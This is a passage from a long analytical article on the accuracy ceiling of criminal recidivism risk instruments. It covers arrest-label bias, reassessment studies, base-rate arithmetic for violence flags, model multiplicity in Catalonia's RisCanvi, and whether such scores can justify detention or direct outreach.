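|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed | 100 | 40 | 32 |
| Lightly policed | 100 | 50 | 20 |

A model that uses only the number of past arrests can't separate these people, so its AUC is 0.50. If its designers add area as an input and train it on arrests, it will rank the heavily policed group as riskier. Its AUC then rises to 0.58 when measured against arrests but falls to 0.45, worse than chance, when measured against offending.

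Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that designers should leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is associated with the recorded outcome in one direction and with the true outcome in the other, or not associated with the true outcome at all. The proof covers squared error and models in which the input has a linear effect. If the records differ from the truth only by independent noise, the common advice to give a model every available input generally holds.

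Designers can check an input's association with arrests in their own data, but they can't observe its association with offending, so they have to argue for it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite two studies that suggest neighbourhood is a risky input. In Seattle, police concentrated on certain places, and Black people who delivered drugs were more likely to be arrested than white people who did. The other study found that the number of speeding tickets differed between neighbourhoods even after accounting for actual speeding, which researchers measured from the movement of mobile phones.

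They then tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained two models to predict real rearrests: a simple one that used age and number of past arrests, and a complex one that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Because they didn't know who had actually reoffended, they simulated reoffending under different assumptions about how being arrested in a heavily policed district related to offending among people of the same age and record. The simple model had the higher AUC against simulated offending when people arrested in these districts were less likely to offend, and the complex model had the higher AUC when they were sufficiently more likely to offend.

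The experiment therefore can't show that location makes real instruments worse, because that depends on an assumption that can't be checked with arrest data. The researchers had more direct evidence from health care, where the records (a synthetic version of real patient files) included both medical costs and illness. A model trained to predict costs from 128 inputs found more of the seriously ill patients than one that also used 22 inputs on past costs and demographics. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, a 2024 paper on proxy outcomes, offers an alternative to dropping such inputs by reworking the arrest example with a statistical model of the unobserved behaviour.

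A new input that raises the AUC shows that predictions of arrest had not reached a ceiling, but the gain may come from predicting police activity rather than reoffending. The linked records in Johnson County and the area codes in the Georgia file could both raise the AUC this way. This matters most for heavily policed groups, since a larger share of the people flagged in them may not reoffend.

### Returns to prison and people who were never released

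Some studies count a return to prison as reoffending. But people on parole can be sent back without a new conviction if they break a condition of release, for example by missing an appointment or failing a drug test. Officers find more of these technical violations among the people they watch most closely, and they often use the risk score to decide whom to watch.

As a result, a worthless instrument can look useful. Suppose it rates 500 people high-risk and 500 low-risk at random, and 30% of each group return to prison for a new crime. Officers supervise the high-risk group more closely and send back another 20% for technical violations, compared with 5% of the low-risk group. The return rates are then 50% and 35%, and the instrument's AUC is 0.58 instead of 0.50. In the earlier comparison of laypeople with the LSI-R, one of the datasets counted returns to custody, so the LSI-R's extra questions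 could have partly predicted how closely people were supervised.

A return to prison can be miscounted as reoffending even when it isn't for a technical violation. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, an instrument that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Courts there can take so long that someone serves a sentence, leaves, and then returns to prison for a crime committed before the first sentence. To separate these cases from reoffending, the researchers turned the legal definition of reoffending into a computer program and had specialists in sentence enforcement correct its labels until the program's labels matched theirs. They could then label about 17,500 releases, 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's own training data. Any agency that has offence dates and reasons for return could do something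 similar.

People who remain in custody have no outcome to correct. In the earlier bail example, the AUC was 0.70 if judges released all 1,000 defendants and 0.65 if they detained 150 of the 200 rated highest. A researcher who sees outcomes for only the 850 released defendants can't calculate the AUC for all 1,000. That AUC would be 0.77 if all 150 detained people would have had a new arrest, and 0.53 if none would have.

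The researcher could assume that the detained people would have behaved like the 50 high-risk people who were released, 70% of whom had a new arrest. This gives the correct 0.70, but only because the example was set up to make this assumption true. Real judges may detain people for reasons that the score leaves out, such as a threat made in court. Without data from a county that releases nearly everyone, researchers should state that their AUC applies only to people whom judges release.

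### Checks with ordinary data

Researchers can't observe all offending, but four checks give some idea of how much outcome error matters.

One way to check for errors in the recorded outcome is to train the same model on the same people to predict any arrest, then an arrest for violence, then a conviction. Police have the most discretion over drug and traffic offences, which they find by looking for them. According to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), many instruments still count drug arrests. If an input such as neighbourhood predicts drug arrests but not violent ones, it probably reflects enforcement. The AUCs are harder to compare, because some crimes may really be more predictable than others.

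Arrests for violent offences are also an imperfect measure. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, cite earlier work that found almost no racial bias in these arrests, but they argue that this claim needs evidence. Convictions exclude some mistaken arrests but miss more offences than arrests do. Of the 50 studies of psychiatric patients that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed, 28 counted only new convictions.

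**Comparing places or periods with different enforcement.** If missed offences are lowering the AUC, the same instrument should have a higher AUC where police catch more offenders. Researchers could test this in England and Wales, where the share of offences with a victim that led to a charge fell from 11.1% in the year to March 2016 to 4.6% in the year to March 2022, before rising to 7.3%. If an instrument's AUC did not change with the charge rate, that would be evidence against a large effect, although police may also have changed which cases they pursued. Within one city, researchers can compare people with the same score in different districts. If arrest rates differ for drug offences but not for violent offences, that suggests the difference comes from policing.

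**Use surveys.** *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) describes a way to estimate hidden offences from national surveys of crime victims and drug users:

crimes = arrests / arrest rate

If police make 20 arrests for an offence in some group, and 5% of such offences lead to an arrest, the group committed about 400 of them. The researchers did this calculation separately for each crime and population group. The method estimates only totals, so it cannot identify who committed the other 380.

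Confidential interviews can help check the recorded outcome for errors, if people answer honestly. In *Criminal Careers of Serious Delinquents in Two Cities*, Brame, Fagan and colleagues compared self-reports with official records for adolescents with serious records in Phoenix and Philadelphia. These adolescents are more like the people courts assess than a national sample is. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small subset when collecting it for everyone costs too much. A few hundred interviews might be too few to train a model, but they could show whether adding an input makes a model better or worse at ranking people by self-reported offending.

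We can apply the formula in reverse to published results. In the first year of the Georgia competition, 31.2% of the men were arrested and the best entry's AUC was about 0.70. The table shows what these figures would imply about offending at different detection rates, if police arrested no one by mistake and caught reoffenders regardless of their scores.

| Assumed share of reoffenders arrested | Implied share who reoffended | Implied AUC against offending |
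|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31% | 0.70 |
| 75% | 42% | 0.74 |
| 60% | 52% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 62% | 0.87 |
| 43% | 73% | 1.00 |

If police arrested fewer than 43% of the men who reoffended, and were no more likely to catch those with high scores, even a perfect forecaster of offending could not reach an AUC of 0.70 against arrest records. Since few crimes lead to an arrest, it seems likely that police caught men with high scores more often, in which case the figures in the last column are probably too high. If police attention drove part of the ranking, as in the two-area example, the true AUC could be below 0.70. A study that runs this check should publish the whole range of results, since a single corrected AUC would depend on a detection rate that nobody has measured.

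## Allowing for events after the prediction

Even with perfect records of offending, a forecaster could not know on the day of release that a parolee will lose his job in March or start using heroin again in June. A death in the family, a new partner or a police stop can also affect whether someone reoffends or whether the police find out. No questionnaire can record these events before they happen. For a forecast covering a fixed period, they are the source of error that comes closest to setting a true ceiling on accuracy.

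Suppose 1,000 people leave prison with identical records. Over the next year 400 of them lose a job, relapse or have some other setback, and 70% of those 400 reoffend. Of the other 600, 20% reoffend. On the day of release the best forecast gives everyone the same 40% risk, so its AUC is 0.50. A forecaster who knew in advance who would have a setback would reach 0.75.

### What a competition to predict children's lives found

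Much of the thinking about such events comes from research on families. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues describe the Fragile Families Challenge, which produced the forecasts of school grades discussed earlier. The organisers had followed thousands of American families with a child born around 2000. They gave 160 teams thousands of variables on each family, collected between the child's birth and age 9, and asked the teams to predict six outcomes at age 15.

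On a scale from 0 (predicting the average for everyone) to 1 (perfect prediction), the best forecasts scored about 0.2 for grades and the household's material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a caregiver's layoff. A simple benchmark scored only slightly worse than the best forecasts and beat many of the teams. It used four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome, or something close to it, measured when the child was 9.

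The teams' forecasts were closer to one another than the best forecast was to the truth, and every team made large errors for the same few families. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables.

To find out which, Lundberg and colleagues had 16 researchers visit 40 of the families and hold 114 interviews with 73 people. In each of three cities, they grouped the children by whether their predicted grades were low, medium or high. From each group they chose the child who had most exceeded the prediction, the child who had fallen furthest below it, and three others at random. The lead interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades, which made it harder to steer a family towards an explanation.

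They found three sources of irreducible error, one of which was events after the last survey. A girl they call Bella was doing well until her father died. Charles, a pupil at an online school, moved his lessons from the dining room to the basement and played video games there. The best model had predicted a grade average of 3.15, but he reported 1.75 that term. His grades recovered once his mother noticed.

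Another source of error was facts that the surveys could have recorded but did not. Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school and her grandparents gave the family a home. The model predicted an average of 3.04 and hers was 3.75. The last source was facts recorded too crudely. Hennessey had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out. The model predicted 2.71 and her average was 1.25.

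Different things mattered in each family, and the interviews did not turn up a small set of extra variables that would have greatly improved the forecasts. But we can't tell from the interviews how much of the error each source caused. Most families can name an event that would explain a bad term, and many children whose grades matched the forecast have presumably had similar upsets.

The outcome was school grades, which the children reported themselves six years after the last input. All three sources of error should also affect predictions of reoffending, but probably in different proportions. Most validation studies follow people for one to three years, which leaves less time for new events. Criminal records also contain far less than the family surveys did, so missing facts probably matter more. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that forecasts may do better when past outcomes are a good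 guide to later ones, or when the horizon is very short, such as a day. Past arrests help to predict new ones, and researchers can shorten the horizon.

### Forecasting again during supervision

The fifth test uses the same people and instrument and changes only the date of the score. Staff score each person at the start of supervision and rescore them regularly. Researchers then compare how well the first and latest scores ranked people, using the same reoffences for both. Every score must predate the offence it is meant to predict, or the test has the same leak as the supervision variables in the Georgia data.

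These studies usually report Harrell's C instead of the AUC because people spend different lengths of time under supervision. C is the chance that, of two people, the one who reoffended sooner had the higher score. Howard and Dixon (2013), in *Identifying change in the likelihood of violent recidivism*, point out that C is lower than the AUC on the same sample, since it also depends on whether early reoffenders scored higher than late ones.

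*Dynamic Risk Scales Decay Over Time*, by Lee, Babchishin and colleagues, is the most direct test. Its larger sample was 4,221 men in British Columbia under supervision for sexual offences. Probation officers scored the men on two instruments. ACUTE-2007 has seven items that can change within days, such as substance abuse and access to victims, and adds five to ten minutes to a routine meeting. STABLE-2007 has 13 slower-moving items, such as impulsivity, and usually needs an interview of 90 minutes or more. Officers typically repeated ACUTE-2007 after about a month and STABLE-2007 after about six months.

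Howard and Dixon studied a much larger group, 196,493 cases in England and Wales. Their instrument, part of OASys, gives up to 60 points for fixed facts such as age and past offences, and up to 40 for things that can change, such as accommodation, alcohol misuse and temper control.

| Study | Outcome | C with first score | C with latest score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, ACUTE-2007 | Any reoffending or breach of conditions | 0.678 | 0.708 | 0.030 |
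| Lee and colleagues, ACUTE-2007 | Violence | 0.634 | 0.666 | 0.032 |
| Lee and colleagues, ACUTE-2007 | Sexual offences | 0.626 | 0.671 | 0.045 |
| Lee and colleagues, STABLE-2007 | Any reoffending or breach of conditions | 0.693 | 0.696 | 0.003 |
| Howard and Dixon | Violence | – | – | 0.005 |
| Howard and Dixon | Homicide and wounding | – | – | 0.008 |

Updating helped a little in every row. The gain of 0.030 is about a tenth of the gap between 0.678 and a perfect 1. Howard and Dixon's gains may be smaller partly because of how the probation service reassessed people. Only 51% of the people still under supervision had a reassessment within the recommended four months, and many reassessments recorded no change, so the scores could have missed events such as a lost job. Lee and colleagues cite a study of adolescents by Viljoen, Gray and colleagues as an exception to the usual finding that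 reassessment helps.

The gain looks much larger in *Enhancing Criminogenic Needs Assessment with Regular Reassessments of Acute Dynamic Risk*, by Lloyd, Stone and Coulter. Federal probation officers in Oklahoma rescored 244 high-risk people about once a month on an instrument called DRAOR, which covers factors including current mood, drug use, work and housing. Criminal history alone had a C of 0.59 for any failure, including revocation (the court ending someone's supervision). Adding the latest ratings of fast-changing factors raised C to 0.77. It also raised C from 0.63 to 0.70 for new crimes and from 0.55 to 0.67 for violence.

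Several things inflate these gains. The ratings brought in new items as well as newer information, so the comparison is partly an example of the third test, which adds inputs. Everyone in the sample was high-risk, which makes criminal history look like a weaker predictor than it would be across a full caseload. Of the 126 failures, 79 were revocations, in which the officer who rates someone as a problem may also have a say. The other 47 were new crimes, 21 of them violent. Still, the latest ratings predicted new crimes even after the researchers accounted for the first ratings, while the first ratings did not add significantly to the prediction once the latest were known, as would be expected if people's circumstances had changed.

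The most frequent data come from New Zealand, where parole officers rated people on DRAOR every week or two. *Trajectories of Change in Acute Dynamic Risk Ratings* (Stone, Lloyd and colleagues, 2023) analysed 92,104 of these assessments for 3,421 people. It combined the ratings with a score based on age, gender and criminal history to forecast reoffending over eight-week periods. The AUCs were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.76, depending on how long the person had been out. That score alone had earlier reached 0.76 for reimprisonment within five years.

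So near-weekly contact and a short horizon did not lift accuracy clearly above the usual range. Lloyd, Hanson and colleagues (2020) found in *Reassessment Improves Prediction of Criminal Recidivism* that updating helped with the same parolees, but Stone and colleagues note that most of the accuracy came from demographic facts and criminal history. Stone and colleagues also acknowledge that some setbacks may trigger an offence too quickly for an officer to record them in the ratings.

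Each of these four instruments was tested by researchers who included one of its developers, so the gains are more likely to be too high than too low. One bias works in the other direction, because an officer who sees a rating rise may step in, and if that prevents an offence, the correct warning will count as a mistake.

### Why a shorter horizon does not always help

Next month seems easier to forecast than the next three years. Yan and Rahal make this point about voting, where the next election is easier to predict than the third one from now. But a short horizon also has a disadvantage when predicting reoffending.

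In a hypothetical group, half the people have a 1% chance of arrest every month and the other half have a 5% chance, and these chances never change. The table shows the best possible AUC for predicting a first arrest within different periods.

| Forecast period | Risk in the lower half | Risk in the higher half | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 5% | 0.67 |
| 12 months | 11% | 46% | 0.71 |
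| 36 months | 30% | 84% | 0.78 |

In a single month, luck largely decides which of the higher-risk people the police arrest. Over three years the police arrest most of them, so the difference between the higher-risk and lower-risk halves is clearer. A longer horizon therefore evens out luck, but it also gives new events time to happen, which makes forecasting harder. These two effects may have cancelled out in New Zealand, where the AUCs for eight weeks and five years were similar, so that similarity doesn't show that later events are unimportant.

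Changing the horizon also changes which reoffences count. When Lee and colleagues counted only reoffences within 30 days of an assessment, STABLE-2007 had a C of 0.746, compared with 0.696 for those within 180 days. This difference isn't good evidence that fresher information improves prediction, since the men's first scores reached 0.745 on the same 30-day reoffences. That is probably because the first assessment was also the latest for many of these men. Comparing first and latest scores is therefore more informative than comparing horizons.

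Even that comparison does not isolate new events. In the example above, the higher-risk half makes up only 27% of those who go two years without an arrest, and the average monthly risk falls from 3% to 2.1%, although nobody's risk has changed. Real records show a similar decline. Hanson (2023), one of the designers of Static-99, wrote in an expert report that after ten years in the community without a new sexual offence, most people with a history of sexual offending are no more likely than other men to commit one. Any agency can use time without an offence to update a forecast, but some of what it reveals was already true on the day of release, and a better assessment might have found it then.

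The gain from updating can therefore overstate the effect of later events, because it includes old facts that were discovered late. It can also understate that effect, because officers miss many events.

### Later information and faulty instruments

The 0.77 from Oklahoma is higher than the 0.70 of the best entry in the Georgia competition partly because the Oklahoma officers could revise their ratings every month until the person reoffended, whereas the Georgia teams had to forecast a whole year from what was known at release. Revocations and differences between the groups of people also account for part of the gap, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the Georgia models were poor.

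In the example of the imaginary 1,000 prisoners, the instrument scores 0.50 at release and 0.75 after the setbacks, with the same items and the same formula on both dates. No redesign would have raised its score at release, because the facts that separate people did not exist yet. The updated score of 0.75 can help a probation officer decide whom to see this week. But a judge could not have known about the setbacks at sentencing, so the updated score can't refute a ceiling on forecasts made on that day.

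### Are setbacks a matter of chance?

An estimate of the ceiling will be too low if it treats every event after release as chance. People with a history of addiction are more likely to relapse, and people who have lost several jobs are more likely to lose the next one. To the extent that facts known at release predict these setbacks, they also predict the reoffending that follows.

Suppose half of the 1,000 prisoners are prone to setbacks, with a 60% chance of one, and the other half have a 20% chance. There are still 400 setbacks, with the same effect on reoffending. The prone half now has a 50% risk of reoffending and the other half a 30% risk.

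| Setbacks at the time of release | Best AUC at release |
|---|---|
| Pure chance | 0.50 |
| Partly foreseeable, as above | 0.60 |
| Fully foreseeable | 0.75 |

The family data suggest that the middle row is the realistic one. The best scores for eviction and layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge were only about 0.05, but that scale gives low numbers for uncommon yes-or-no events. If one caregiver in five had a layoff, a well-calibrated forecast scoring 0.05 would have an AUC of about 0.66. Layoffs would then be roughly as predictable as rearrest, even six years ahead.

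Howard and Dixon found that people's employability at the first assessment predicted violence better than later changes in employability, which they take as a sign of a stable underlying trait. For housing, the changes were the better predictor. Housing made up 10% of the points for changeable factors but 24% of the shifts in risk during supervision, so losing a home looks more like an event that changes a person's risk.

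Sudden events may also cause less reoffending than their prominence in people's life stories suggests. Stone and colleagues cite research in which 22% of recently reimprisoned men reported a destabilising event in the month before their latest offence. Some of the others may have forgotten such an event, or may not have thought of a chance to steal something as one.

The New Zealand ratings could help separate foreseeable setbacks from the rest. Researchers would train a model on the facts known at release to forecast whose ratings for work, housing or drug use will worsen over the next three months. The release-day score should account for any setback the model can forecast. If good models fail to forecast most setbacks, as the family interviews suggest they will, the limit that the unforeseen ones place on accuracy is a better candidate for a true ceiling than anything the other four tests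 can measure.

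## What a ceiling would mean for decisions about people

A judge deciding today whether to release someone has only today's predictions, whether chance or thin records limit their accuracy. The cause of the limit matters much more to an agency considering a new database or instrument.

### How often a high-risk label is right

A judge sees a label on one person, and how likely that label is to be right depends heavily on the base rate. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives rough figures for an instrument with an AUC of 0.70:

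| Base rate | Share of high-risk flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 70% |
| 10% | about 25% |
| 3% | about 10% |

As reoffending becomes rarer, people who will not reoffend increasingly outnumber those who will, so even a low rate of mistaken flags can produce more wrong flags than right ones. The figures already allow for stricter cutoffs when reoffending is rarer. If scores follow a bell curve in each group, those cutoffs flag about 20%, 10% and 5% of the people who do not reoffend.

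Validation studies often report results for common outcomes, which can mislead a court worried about violence. Pollanen puts the rate of any new arrest at 20% to 30% and the rate of arrest for a violent felony before trial at 2% to 5%.

Pollanen calculated from the Broward County records that COMPAS's high-risk label for violence flagged 39.6% of the people who had a new violent arrest and 9.2% of those who did not. Among 1,000 defendants, 30 of whom would have a violent arrest if released, a label with those rates would flag about 12 of the 30 and miss the other 18. It would also flag about 89 of the other 970, so about 12% of the 101 people flagged would have a violent arrest if released. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

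| Base rate | Violent arrests per 1,000 people | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.3% (the Broward file) | 173 | 69 | 76 | 47% |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 87 | 18% |
| 3% | 30 | 12 | 89 | 12% |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 91 | 4% |

These error rates may make COMPAS look more accurate than it is. Pollanen used a Broward file with 4,743 people, while the full file has 7,214. Both files contain about 800 violent arrests (17.3% of the smaller file and 11% of the larger), so the smaller file seems to leave out people whose only new arrests were for nonviolent offences. Those people probably had higher scores than people with no new arrest, so including them would raise the false positive rate and further lower the share of correct flags.

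Pollanen also expresses the result as a "number needed to detain", adapted from a measure that doctors use for treatments. It is one divided by the share of flags that are correct. In the 3% example, a court would have to detain eight or nine flagged people to prevent one violent offence, assuming that detention prevents the offence and does not cause later ones.

The number may be much higher for borderline defendants. Pollanen cites a 2018 study by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, which relied on judges being assigned largely by chance. Releasing defendants whom a stricter judge would have detained raised violent crime by about 0.5 percentage points. That is about one violent crime for every 200 people released, although these are people about whom judges disagree, not people whom an instrument flagged.

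### The likelihood ratio wall

Dividing 39.6% by 9.2% gives 4.3, which is the label's likelihood ratio. It measures how much more often the instrument flags people who go on to have a violent arrest than people who do not. Bayes' theorem connects it to the share of correct flags:

odds that a flag is right = likelihood ratio × odds in the whole group

At a base rate of 3%, the odds in the whole group are 3 to 97. For a flag to be right at least half the time, its likelihood ratio must be at least 97 / 3, or about 32. The minimum is 19 at a base rate of 5%, 49 at 2% and 99 at 1%. Pollanen estimates that current instruments reach likelihood ratios of only 2 to 6.

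Recalibrating the scores does not close this gap, because the same people will still be at the top of the list. A stricter cutoff can raise the likelihood ratio, but the instrument then misses more of the people who go on to have a violent arrest. With bell-curve scores and an AUC of 0.70, a cutoff strict enough to reach a ratio of 32 would catch only about one in 50,000 of them. An instrument would need an AUC of about 0.94 to catch half of them and be right about half of the people it flags.

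One objection is that the base rates come from people whom judges released, and the people they detained may be more dangerous. Pollanen replies that even if the true base rate were 6% instead of 3%, the required likelihood ratio would still be about 16.

#### Heavily policed groups

Pollanen also argues that heavy policing lowers the share of flags that are correct. The example is a simplified instrument that counts ten yes-or-no risk markers, such as past arrests, and flags anyone with enough of them. In the example, two groups have the same 3% rate of violence, and the people who will be violent have the same markers in both. Among everyone else, 15% of the less policed group and 35% of the more policed group have each marker, because police record more of what people in the second group do.

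| | Less policed group | More policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags per 1,000 people | 19 | 19 |
| Wrong flags per 1,000 people | 11 | 144 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 11% |

The size of the gap depends on the assumptions. When Pollanen also made the markers 10% more common among violent people in the heavily policed group, the gap shrank from about sixfold to about fivefold.

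The evidence from real cases is weaker. In the Broward data, black defendants had 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants on average, but a false positive rate 2.9 times as high (14.2% against 4.9%). The model predicts this pattern, but Pollanen does not claim that policing caused it. If policing had, we might expect black defendants' flags to be right less often. But Chouldechova found that black and white defendants with the same COMPAS score were rearrested at about the same rate. Heavier policing could hide a difference, though, by adding arrests to the recorded outcome as well as to the inputs.

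#### What the argument covers

Pollanen limits the argument to decisions that take away a person's liberty based on predictions of a rare outcome. The argument applies less strongly to predictions of any new arrest, and it does not rule out using scores to plan or offer services. The error rates come from one county and are based on arrests, so they may partly reflect police activity.

The arithmetic holds whatever causes the ceiling, so if a court uses one of these labels now, most of its flags for rare violence will be wrong. Pollanen takes current likelihood ratios as given and thinks criminal history and administrative records are unlikely to yield the very large gains needed to change this. That judgement is plausible, but it covers only present inputs, and new ones might do better. Pollanen opposes collecting more invasive data to find out.

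### Equally accurate models that disagree about a person

When accuracy levels off, many models are equally accurate but can give the same person different predictions. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Singh and Castillo measured how much it matters for RisCanvi, whose scores Catalan prisons consider in decisions about parole, sentence conditions and treatment.

RisCanvi uses 43 facts about each prisoner. Singh and Castillo used the same facts to build new models that add up whole-number points, and found 78 alternatives that were almost as accurate as the best one and had similar error rates across groups. The models gave quite different weights to the same facts, but two picked at random made the same prediction for 91% of the 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 made the same prediction for nearly 70% of these people. For the other 560 or so, the prediction would depend on which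 model the prison service chose.

Most of those people had scores near the cutoff. Suppose 100 people share a record and have a 52% risk of reoffending. A model that predicts "yes" for all of them is correct for about 52, and one that predicts "no" is correct for about 48. Among 1,881 people, that difference changes accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, so accuracy is little help in choosing between the two models.

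The models could have disagreed much more, since Singh and Castillo's formula guarantees only 54% average agreement among 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people. The real models agreed more because they mostly made mistakes about the same people. This may not happen with other data, and earlier studies found substantial disagreement on other datasets, including COMPAS. Singh and Castillo also considered only models that add up points and never raise a score for progress in rehabilitation. Both restrictions limit how far the models can differ.

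#### The lowest-risk rule

They propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces, so someone counts as a likely reoffender only if every model classifies them as one. The table converts their results into counts per 1,000 people, about 290 of whom reoffended.

| Method | Wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as now used | 37 | 244 | 71.5% |
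| One new model | 305 | 49 | 64.6% |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 197 | 90 | 71.2% |
| "No" for everyone | 0 | 290 | 71% |

The lowest-risk rule has much higher accuracy than a single new model, but no higher than forecasting "no" for everyone. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct predictions among reoffenders and the share among everyone else, is almost the same for the single model (70.0%) and the rule (70.6%). The rule mostly trades one kind of error for another, wrongly flagging 108 fewer people but missing 41 more reoffenders. A single model with a higher cutoff would make a similar trade.

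Part of the rule's success also comes from the training data. The researchers could not confirm that someone was a non-reoffender until five years after release, so for the most recent years they could train only on people who had already reoffended. This probably made the models overestimate risk, which a rule that favours low scores would help correct.

The better argument for the rule is about fairness. Singh and Castillo cite *favor rei*, the legal principle that doubt should benefit the accused. Prisoners usually cannot see how the instrument calculates their score, so they cannot show that an equally good model would have rated them lower. The rule in effect gives them the benefit of that lower rating automatically. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that this would reduce public safety.

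Some of the disagreement comes from the inputs now in use, since better ones would move people away from the cutoff. If chance sets the ceiling, many people will stay near the cutoff, and prisons will always need a rule for them. Prisons could adopt the lowest-risk rule now.

### Choosing a tool when accuracy is level

If several instruments rank people about equally well, an agency should choose between them on cost, openness, calibration and stability. This advice is based on the information instruments use now, so it applies even if the ceiling is temporary. It would change if a supplier showed a real gain from new information.

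A complex model has little advantage when a simpler one predicts about as well, as happened in Georgia, Florida, Kentucky and Catalonia. In Catalonia, an outside audit had recommended replacing RisCanvi with CatBoost, a boosted-tree method. Singh and Castillo's point-based models matched CatBoost on the 2019 releases, with a balanced accuracy of 70.0% against 70.7%. Both did far better than the current RisCanvi, at 55.3%, partly because they had much more training data. Some of the gap may also come from where each model sets its cutoff. Still, an agency should probably retrain its existing instrument before buying another.

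Secrecy would be easier to defend if secret formulas predicted better, but COMPAS's middling AUC gives no sign that they do. Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, looked for people whose prediction would stay the same whatever they did. They trained models on records of 29,400 people from New York State to predict arrest within three years, then checked whether anyone predicted to reoffend would get a different prediction with fewer or no past arrests and more participation in prison programmes. For 17.3% of those predicted to reoffend, almost no such change altered the prediction. For these people, the models relied mainly on age at release and history of drug abuse.

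A prediction that a person's conduct cannot change can still be accurate, since young men do have high arrest rates. Whether a court should use such a prediction is a question of justice, and judges can consider it only if they know about the problem. Publishing the formula does not ensure that they will. Cheon and colleagues cite a simple score from the Pennsylvania Sentencing Commission that predicted reoffending for every man under 21, even those with no criminal record. Outside experts audited the score periodically but did not notice this. The new test only involves entering made-up cases and seeing the results, so an agency could require any supplier to allow it, even one that keeps its formula secret.

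An agency can easily check calibration against its own past cases and print the observed reoffending rate for each score on its reports. For a violence flag with a likelihood ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3%, Pollanen proposes a notice to the judge that such flags are right about one time in nine.

A stable model matters most when staff assess people repeatedly. If an agency changes its model between two assessments, a prisoner who has made progress may get a worse score because the new model gives that progress less weight. Agencies also need rules on who may use a score. Singh and Castillo cite press reports from Catalonia that prosecutors opposed parole by quoting an original high RisCanvi score, even though prison staff had lowered the rating and given their reasons.

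### More data or more services?

The cause of the ceiling matters most for decisions about spending. If events after the assessment limit accuracy, more data will improve predictions little, but help after release could still prevent some of those events.

The outreach programme in Johnson County, Kansas, shows that modest accuracy can be enough to direct help. The return rate was 46% in the top 5% of scores and 2% in the bottom 5%, so detaining everyone in the top group would have been unnecessary more than half the time. When staff phone people or knock on their doors to offer mental health care, a wrong flag does little harm, and the person may need the care anyway. The county had also been missing many of the people with high scores. Of the 100 highest scorers in January 2019, only ten had any contact with the county's mental health centre in the following month.

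Rodolfa and colleagues then tested whether outreach helped by sampling people from high, middle and low score ranges and randomly assigning them to receive it or not. The table shows the estimates for the high-score group, which had 276 people in the outreach arm and 232 in the comparison arm.

| Outcome within a year | Without outreach | Estimated effect of outreach | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
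| Used the mental health centre | 16% | +10.8 points | 0.002 |
| Ambulance call | 17% | −2.9 points | 0.37 |
| Arrest in the two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | 0.10 |
| New jail booking | 51% | −3.7 points | 0.41 |
| Days in jail | 44 | −12 days | 0.08 |

Outreach clearly led more people to use the service. The other estimates all suggest a benefit, but each could be due to chance, and the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted both policing and the outreach. Effects on criminal justice outcomes were small and inconsistent among people with middle and low scores. So the trial supports offering this kind of help to people with the highest scores, but it doesn't establish that the help reduces crime.

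Spending on linked records can be roughly compared with spending on more effective outreach. If the estimated effect of outreach is correct, it prevents about 7% of bookings. Reaching the 82 people whom the linked records correctly identified would then prevent about 5.7 returns to jail, compared with about 5.1 for the 73 whom a count of past bookings would have found. An outreach service that was twice as effective would prevent about 10 even with the simpler list. The effect is uncertain, and the linked records may have other uses, but better ranking adds little when outreach has a small effect.

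Risk scores are also limited as a guide to who should receive services, because the people most likely to reoffend are not necessarily those a service would help most. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that data from a larger trial could be used to train a model to predict who benefits. Singh and Castillo think prisons should not base rehabilitation programmes on RisCanvi's risk scores.

Programs meant to help people also need to be checked for fairness. Among people who later returned to jail, white people were 50% more likely than non-white people to be on the outreach list. Rodolfa and colleagues found that setting a separate cutoff for each group could remove the gap without making the list less accurate overall.

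### Can such accuracy justify detention?

Supporters of risk assessment argue that it should be compared with judges, who have to make predictions anyway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review several such comparisons. In a 2018 study, Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. The judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. In simulations, following a machine-learning model instead could have cut crime (measured mainly by missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

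Results for instruments in use are less encouraging. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the PSA's recommendations produced more false positives than judges did on their own, and so more unnecessary cash bail. In the first randomised trial, of 1,891 cases, judges who saw the PSA's recommendations followed them 70% of the time but made about as many errors as judges who did not see them. Angelova and colleagues found that some judges improved on the algorithm when they overruled it, apparently because they made better use of facts it lacked. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

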